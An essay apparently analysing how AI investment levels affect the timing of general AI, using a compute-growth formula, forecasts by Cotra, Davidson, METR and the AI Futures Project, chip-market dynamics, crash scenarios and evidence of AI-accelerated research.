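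Most AI forecasters have so far expected too little. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had reached $100 billion by July. But Todd also found that company leaders, who set the budgets, had been slightly too optimistic. The record therefore justifies more spending than most outsiders would have thought sensible, though perhaps no more than the companies already planned.

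### What is good for shareholders and what is good for everyone

Even a perfect forecast of profits wouldn't settle how much the world should spend. Suppose a $100 billion data centre returns $80 billion to its investors and gives customers another $60 billion of benefits they don't pay for. The investors lose $20 billion, but society gains $40 billion. If the models it trains also cause $70 billion of expected harm to other people, society loses $30 billion.

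The historian John Turner uses the term "useful bubble" for spending that loses investors' money but benefits society. Railway investors in the nineteenth century and internet investors in the 1990s helped pay for infrastructure that other people later used, according to Mint. AI may leave less behind, because computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a large site and chips lose value much faster than railway lines. Buildings, power connections and the knowledge gained from research would last longer.

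Some race models predict that fear of rivals leads firms to overinvest. If they are right, the cost of that rivalry would offset some of the benefits that companies can't capture.

Golub doubts that the world underinvests in AI research, because developers don't compensate others for the risks they impose on them, such as losing control of weapons. GATE's optional setting for research covers only benefits that developers don't capture, and its planner's calculations leave out these harms. Potlogea and Ho accept that such harms must be weighed against their conclusion that investment is too low.

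The total also doesn't show what the money is spent on. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, even under relatively conservative assumptions about people's attitude to risk. A lab could therefore spend more on chips than its shareholders would like and still spend too little on safety.

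## How much would slower or faster spending move the date?

Chips and algorithms would keep improving whether spending on AI grew, levelled off or collapsed. The more of the remaining progress these improvements could produce on their own, the less spending would change the date of general AI.

### A formula for the delay

Forecasters often measure progress in effective compute, which grows when labs spend more, when a dollar buys more computing power, and when algorithms need less of it. These gains multiply, so logarithms give the waiting time:

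years to general AI = log(required multiple) ÷ (log S + log P + log A)

- The required multiple is how many times today's effective compute general AI needs.
- S is the yearly growth factor for spending. If S is 2.5, spending rises 2.5-fold each year.
- P is the yearly growth factor for price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys.
- A is the yearly growth factor for algorithmic efficiency.

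The table uses assumed growth rates for a system that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute.

| Case | S | P | A | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3 | 9.8-fold | 3.0 |
| Spending grows twice as much each year | 5 | 1.3 | 3 | 19.5-fold | 2.3 |
| Spending stays flat | 1 | 1.3 | 3 | 3.9-fold | 5.1 |
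| Spending stays flat and algorithms improve more slowly | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.6-fold | 7.2 |

Algorithms improve more slowly in the last case because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a lab with a flat budget can run fewer large experiments.

In this example, ending the growth in spending delays the date by two to four years, while raising S from 2.5 to 5 brings it forward by only about eight months. If a single large deal doubled a lab's budget and spending then grew at its old rate, the lab would reach the threshold less than four months sooner.

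The delay also depends on the required multiple, which nobody knows. If general AI needs only ten times today's effective compute, flat spending delays it by about eight months. If it needs a million times as much, the delay is about four years, even if algorithms keep improving at the same pace. Someone who thinks general AI is close should therefore expect spending to change the date less. If general AI needs a new idea that more effective compute wouldn't help anyone find, the formula doesn't apply.

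With the growth rates that Epoch AI measures for training costs (3.5) and chips (1.49), and the same assumed value for algorithms, the wait is 2.5 years. Flat spending lengthens it to 4.6 years, again a delay of about two years.

### What earlier forecasters expected investors to pay

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI from biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. To turn this into a date, she had to guess how much investors would be willing to spend. She assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that the cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. Her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

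Cotra's starting figure was reasonable. Estimates for GPT-4.5's final training run, from early 2025, range from $130 million to $1.2 billion. But Cotra expected spending to double every two years, which is 1.4-fold growth a year, while training costs have grown 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold a year. Changing only the spending growth rate in the example above to Cotra's lengthens the wait from 3.0 to 4.0 years. Cotra also expected algorithms to take two to three years to become twice as efficient, and price-performance to double every two and a half years. With all three of Cotra's rates, the wait is almost eight years. Cotra underestimated how fast investors would increase spending, but faster algorithms account for more of the difference in the wait.

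The 1% ceiling is harder to compare with what happened, because Cotra meant the cost of one training run, not total investment. The ceiling would be about $320 billion today. The four-month run on a gigawatt site would cost less than a hundredth of that, although total American AI investment is already almost twice the ceiling.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which investors spend more as AI automates more work, and AI also speeds up research on chips and algorithms. His central estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Investors have since behaved roughly as the model assumes. The hyperscalers raised their capital expenditure even faster in 2026, as revenue from AI grew rapidly.

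Sarma and colleagues warn that nobody has independently validated the most influential compute-based models. They also want forecasters to say how their dates would change under different investment scenarios, because a decision-maker can't tell from a single date what difference a policy would make.

### What happens when compute slows down?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts AI progress if growth in compute slows. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, developed the measure and found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

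The argument has three steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute.
2. Algorithms improve as fast as experiments allow. Experiments need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find.
3. Time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates. In this model, that can happen only if each percentage increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage.

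It follows that a lab can't keep up the pace by relying on algorithms, because their progress slows along with the growth of compute:

future growth of time horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of time horizon ÷ past growth of compute)

If compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, time horizons also grow half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers' work matters as well as compute. With staff numbers growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still cut time horizon growth by about 45%.

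To test the third step, they compared large and small models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use much the same methods, so they differ mainly in compute. Ten times as much compute was associated with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. But the gains levelled off slightly among the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

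The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections from September 2025, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. With the slowdown, AI that succeeds at month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown. If larger models also bring diminishing returns, as the levelling off might suggest, even AI that can do week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

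In the earlier example, this theory implies a much longer delay from flat spending than the table does. Compute would grow 1.3-fold a year instead of 3.25-fold. Algorithmic progress would eventually slow to about 1.3-fold a year too, and general AI would take about 14 years instead of 3. That is probably too long, because algorithmic progress would take time to slow down. Still, the date depends heavily on whether researchers can keep finding better methods without more compute.

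There are good reasons to doubt that the link is so tight. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicts that limits on compute will slow growth only somewhat, because labs will put more money into algorithms instead. Progress hasn't been steady either. Epoch AI found that it sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI has since planned to spend far more, so the 2029 and 2033 dates are outdated. The estimated delays are more useful, because they indicate how much time a slowdown could add if compute really does limit research.

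The study also shows how uncertain A is. It estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. With the example's figures for spending and chips, the wait for a 1,000-fold increase could be 1.4 to 3.7 years. That range is wider than the difference in wait between S = 2.5 and S = 5.

### How long can labs grow faster than the industry?

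A lab's compute can temporarily grow faster than the world's if the lab takes a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the chips operating at the end of the year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30%. Google and Meta owned about another third, but their AI labs probably used only around half of that share.

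Labs can get more compute by renting chips that were being used for something else. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This gave Anthropic a lot more compute without adding any to the world's total.

The room for such deals is limited. If a lab quadruples its compute each year while the world total triples, its share grows by a third annually. If the five largest frontier labs together started with just under half of the total at the end of 2025 and all grew at that rate, they would be using all the world's compute by about the middle of 2028. If only OpenAI and Anthropic grew that fast, they could sustain that rate into the early 2030s.

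Once the labs use nearly all the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. To keep it growing fourfold a year, companies would have to buy four times as much computing power each year as the year before. Better chips would cover part of the increase:

required growth in capital expenditure ≈ 4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7-fold a year

Capital expenditure would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is close to what the imaginary planner in the GATE model would spend. Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI has already started to speed up the whole economy.

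If capital expenditure instead kept growing 70% a year, the computing power companies bought would grow about 2.5-fold a year. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the wait for a 1,000-fold increase would rise from 2.8 years to 3.4. If the labs could no longer take a larger share, they would therefore reach that increase about eight months later in this example, a much shorter delay than if spending stopped growing completely.

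### When more money doesn't buy more compute

All these calculations assume that labs can buy chips at the usual price. But factories can't raise output immediately, so when every lab has more money, some of that money goes to higher prices. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year. If a lab's budget grows 2.5-fold while prices rise 30%, the lab gets only 1.9 times as much compute.

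Prices help show whether chips or money is the limit at a given time. If chips are scarce, rents rise and buyers pay extra for quick delivery, as Anthropic did for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. If money is scarce, rents fall and chips stay unsold because buyers who want them can't pay. Different labs can face different limits at the same time. OpenAI had to lower its fundraising target that autumn, while Anthropic was paying extra for compute.

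Some physical limits also take longer to overcome than others. A gigawatt data centre takes two years to build, but in some regions a power plant has to wait years longer than that to connect to the grid. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A new chip or memory factory takes years to build, and a company will build one only if it believes demand will last. Money can eventually remove each of these limits, but a lab may have to pay for the memory factory as well as the data centre, through higher prices or advance payments.

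A site started now will open in early 2029. Extra spending can matter before then only by changing who uses the chips that already exist or are on order. That can help one lab while setting another back, but it makes general AI arrive sooner only if the buyer uses the chips for more productive research than the other lab would have.

### What would a crash stop first?

If investors lost confidence, companies would first cut spending they hadn't yet committed to. Developers would postpone data centres with no tenant or loan, and labs would drop deals that weren't yet firm, which total $213.8 billion for Anthropic. Next, labs would leave contracts with short notice periods, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX. Builders would probably finish most nearly complete sites, because the remaining cost would be small compared with the income.

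Labs short of money are more likely to cut research than service to customers, because customers bring in cash. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $3 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill on serving users. If it had to cut the bill by a third and kept all its users, research compute would fall by about half, so a crash could slow research more than the drop in total spending suggests. But if customers left too, the lab could use the freed chips for research for as long as it could pay for them.

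If spending slowed, companies would keep running the chips they had already installed. A gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year including capital, but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Once the capital is spent, the owner is better off running the site at any rent above $0.9 billion a year, so rents could fall by almost 90% before it made sense to switch the chips off.

The world's stock of computing power would also keep growing unless companies stopped buying chips altogether. The stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If companies spent the same amount on chips the next year and got 49% more performance per dollar, the stock would double. If they spent half as much, it would still grow by about 50%.

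#### Who would buy the chips?

Lenders would take over some of the equipment and sell or rent it to whoever still had cash. The hyperscalers are obvious buyers, since most of them have profitable businesses outside AI. Even without a crash, Anthropic agreed to pay $15 billion a year to rent chips at Colossus 1 that a competitor could spare. After a crash, a surviving lab might get a similar site for a fraction of that price, and could for a time do more research with less money. State-linked funds could also buy chips cheaply.

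Something similar happened after the dot-com bust. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre-optic network, listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, owned by Singapore's state investment fund, later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The original investors lost nearly everything, but the cables stayed in use under an owner that could afford to charge much less.

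Britain's railway boom of the 1840s shows that construction can continue after investors turn pessimistic. Share prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen by more than half by 1850, but construction spending didn't peak until 1847. Many investors had paid only a deposit on their shares, and the companies could demand the rest as building went on. Long leases and minimum purchase commitments could similarly sustain spending on AI, as long as the labs and their guarantors could still pay.

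But chips lose value much faster than tracks or cables. A chip stored for two years would compete with new ones that offer 2.2 times as much performance per dollar, so buyers would need to use second-hand chips soon.

#### How long would a crash delay general AI?

In the example from the table, if spending stops growing for two years and then resumes its usual growth, general AI arrives about 10 months late. If algorithms also improve only twofold a year during the freeze, the delay is about 14 months. A lasting 50% cut in the level of spending would add almost four more months.

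The delay would be longer if researchers left the field or suppliers cancelled new factories, because later money couldn't replace them quickly. But many labs working with cheap chips might find more efficient methods than a few rich ones would. Past busts provide little evidence on either point, because railways don't help people invent better railways the way compute helps researchers improve AI.

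### Can revenue pay for faster growth?

A lab that earns enough from customers can increase its spending without outside investors. Anthropic's revenue rose about 45% in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would grow 4.4-fold in a year, faster than training costs have been growing. If a lab's spending on compute grew that fast, the wait for a 1,000-fold increase would fall from 3.0 years to 2.4.

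That estimate of about seven months saved is probably too optimistic. Few companies keep growing 45% a quarter, and if all the labs grew that fast, they would bid up the price of the same chips. But revenue makes a lab less vulnerable to a crash. Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly all its operating costs, so it could keep most of its research going even if investors withdrew, while OpenAI would have to cut much more.

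### Automated research as a substitute for capital

AI could also speed up research on algorithms and so raise A without any increase in S. In the table's example, algorithms improve threefold a year. If AI doubled that pace, algorithms would make two years of progress in one and improve ninefold a year. General AI would then take 2.8 years with flat spending, compared with 3.0 years if spending grows 2.5-fold a year and AI doesn't speed up the research.

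The strongest evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week study of the company's internal work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

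Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If research depended only on their work, progress should have sped up far more than 1.9 times. They may have overestimated their gains, or experiments may still take as long and need as many chips as before. METR nevertheless saw no evidence of a bottleneck large enough to prevent further progress.

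The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each lab has sped up once, by a similar amount, so Anthropic may have gained later from the same training method. In that case, the speedup would be a one-time increase, and there would be less reason to expect AI to keep accelerating research.

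#### What the pretraining data show

OpenAI has published a different measure of its progress, called log-perplexity or loss. It shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, which the model learns to do in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. A lower loss is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the loss on a sample of the company's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

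Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examine these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to reduce the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 at the earlier rate, but about one year at the later rate.

OpenAI attributes most of the sudden improvement to long-term investment in research and compute, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute all at once. If so, the improvement came largely from money that investors had supplied much earlier, rather than from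 AI replacing capital, and its pace won't last once OpenAI has caught up.

The measure also misses a lot of progress. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models became far more capable. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. According to figures from his article quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss of about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either and scores 137.

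Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took much less. The middle of the estimates given earlier for GPT-4.5 implies roughly 2 × 10²⁶. Anthropic therefore made much better models in 2026 without a larger final training run than OpenAI's in early 2025. Much of the extra money evidently went into experiments and serving customers, and better methods accounted for the rest of the improvement.

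#### Does automated research still need chips?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments, not researchers' time, limits how fast algorithms improve. If they are right, a lab gains little by adding a million automated researchers who share the same chips. Their model therefore rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware.

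In July 2026, METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement (METR 2026). The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with up to $10,000 per attempt. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, by a very uncertain estimate. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the training 1% to 1.5% faster.

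On that evidence, AI could replace only very small research budgets. But the contestants had already made the training more than 20 times as fast, so few easy gains remained, and the models were weaker than those Anthropic now uses internally. METR notes that the measure stops working once agents keep their advantage at every budget. By many definitions, AI research would then be automated.

Some algorithms also bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% of the effort in a small run but quadruples efficiency in a run 100,000 times as large. If many discoveries are like this, some of the progress that labs credit to better algorithms depends on bigger budgets, and automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than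 past trends suggest. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and compute grows only a little between measurements. But the companies haven't published the data needed to check this.

### If AI researchers arrive in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, puts many of these effects into one model. The model calculates when effective compute will reach the level needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe three ways to set that level: from time horizons, from labs' revenue, or from "coding uplift", which is how much AI speeds up engineers. They prefer uplift, and extrapolate the gain above normal speed. If AI made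 engineers three times as fast today, the gain would be 2. If the gain doubled every six months, it would reach 16 after 18 months, and engineers would be 17 times as fast. (These numbers are invented.)

The forecasts have changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The four reasons it listed all concerned measured or expected progress in coding, not investors' plans. One was that Kokotajlo now thought an AI would need a time horizon of one year instead of three. A change of judgment about that threshold can therefore move the date as much as a large change in spending.

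By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had inferred from METR's study that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. At that pace, the three-year wait in the example would shrink to about 21 months with no additional capital. All the group's forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that point a lab would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI.

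Slower growth in compute could still make this forecast wrong. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They expected training compute and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which would delay progress unless automated research made up for it. Their November forecast depends on automated research doing so.

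Others are less sure. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data showing that, from June to October, the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict.

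Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, expects a much longer wait. In 2025, he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that general AI was about three decades away. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

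Investors' choices matter much more if Erdil is right. A data centre ordered today will open too late to affect a breakthrough in 2027. Such a breakthrough would depend on chips that already exist and on how labs divide them between research and customers. If full automation is still 14 years away, most of the spending that leads to it hasn't happened yet, and a long slump could delay it by years.
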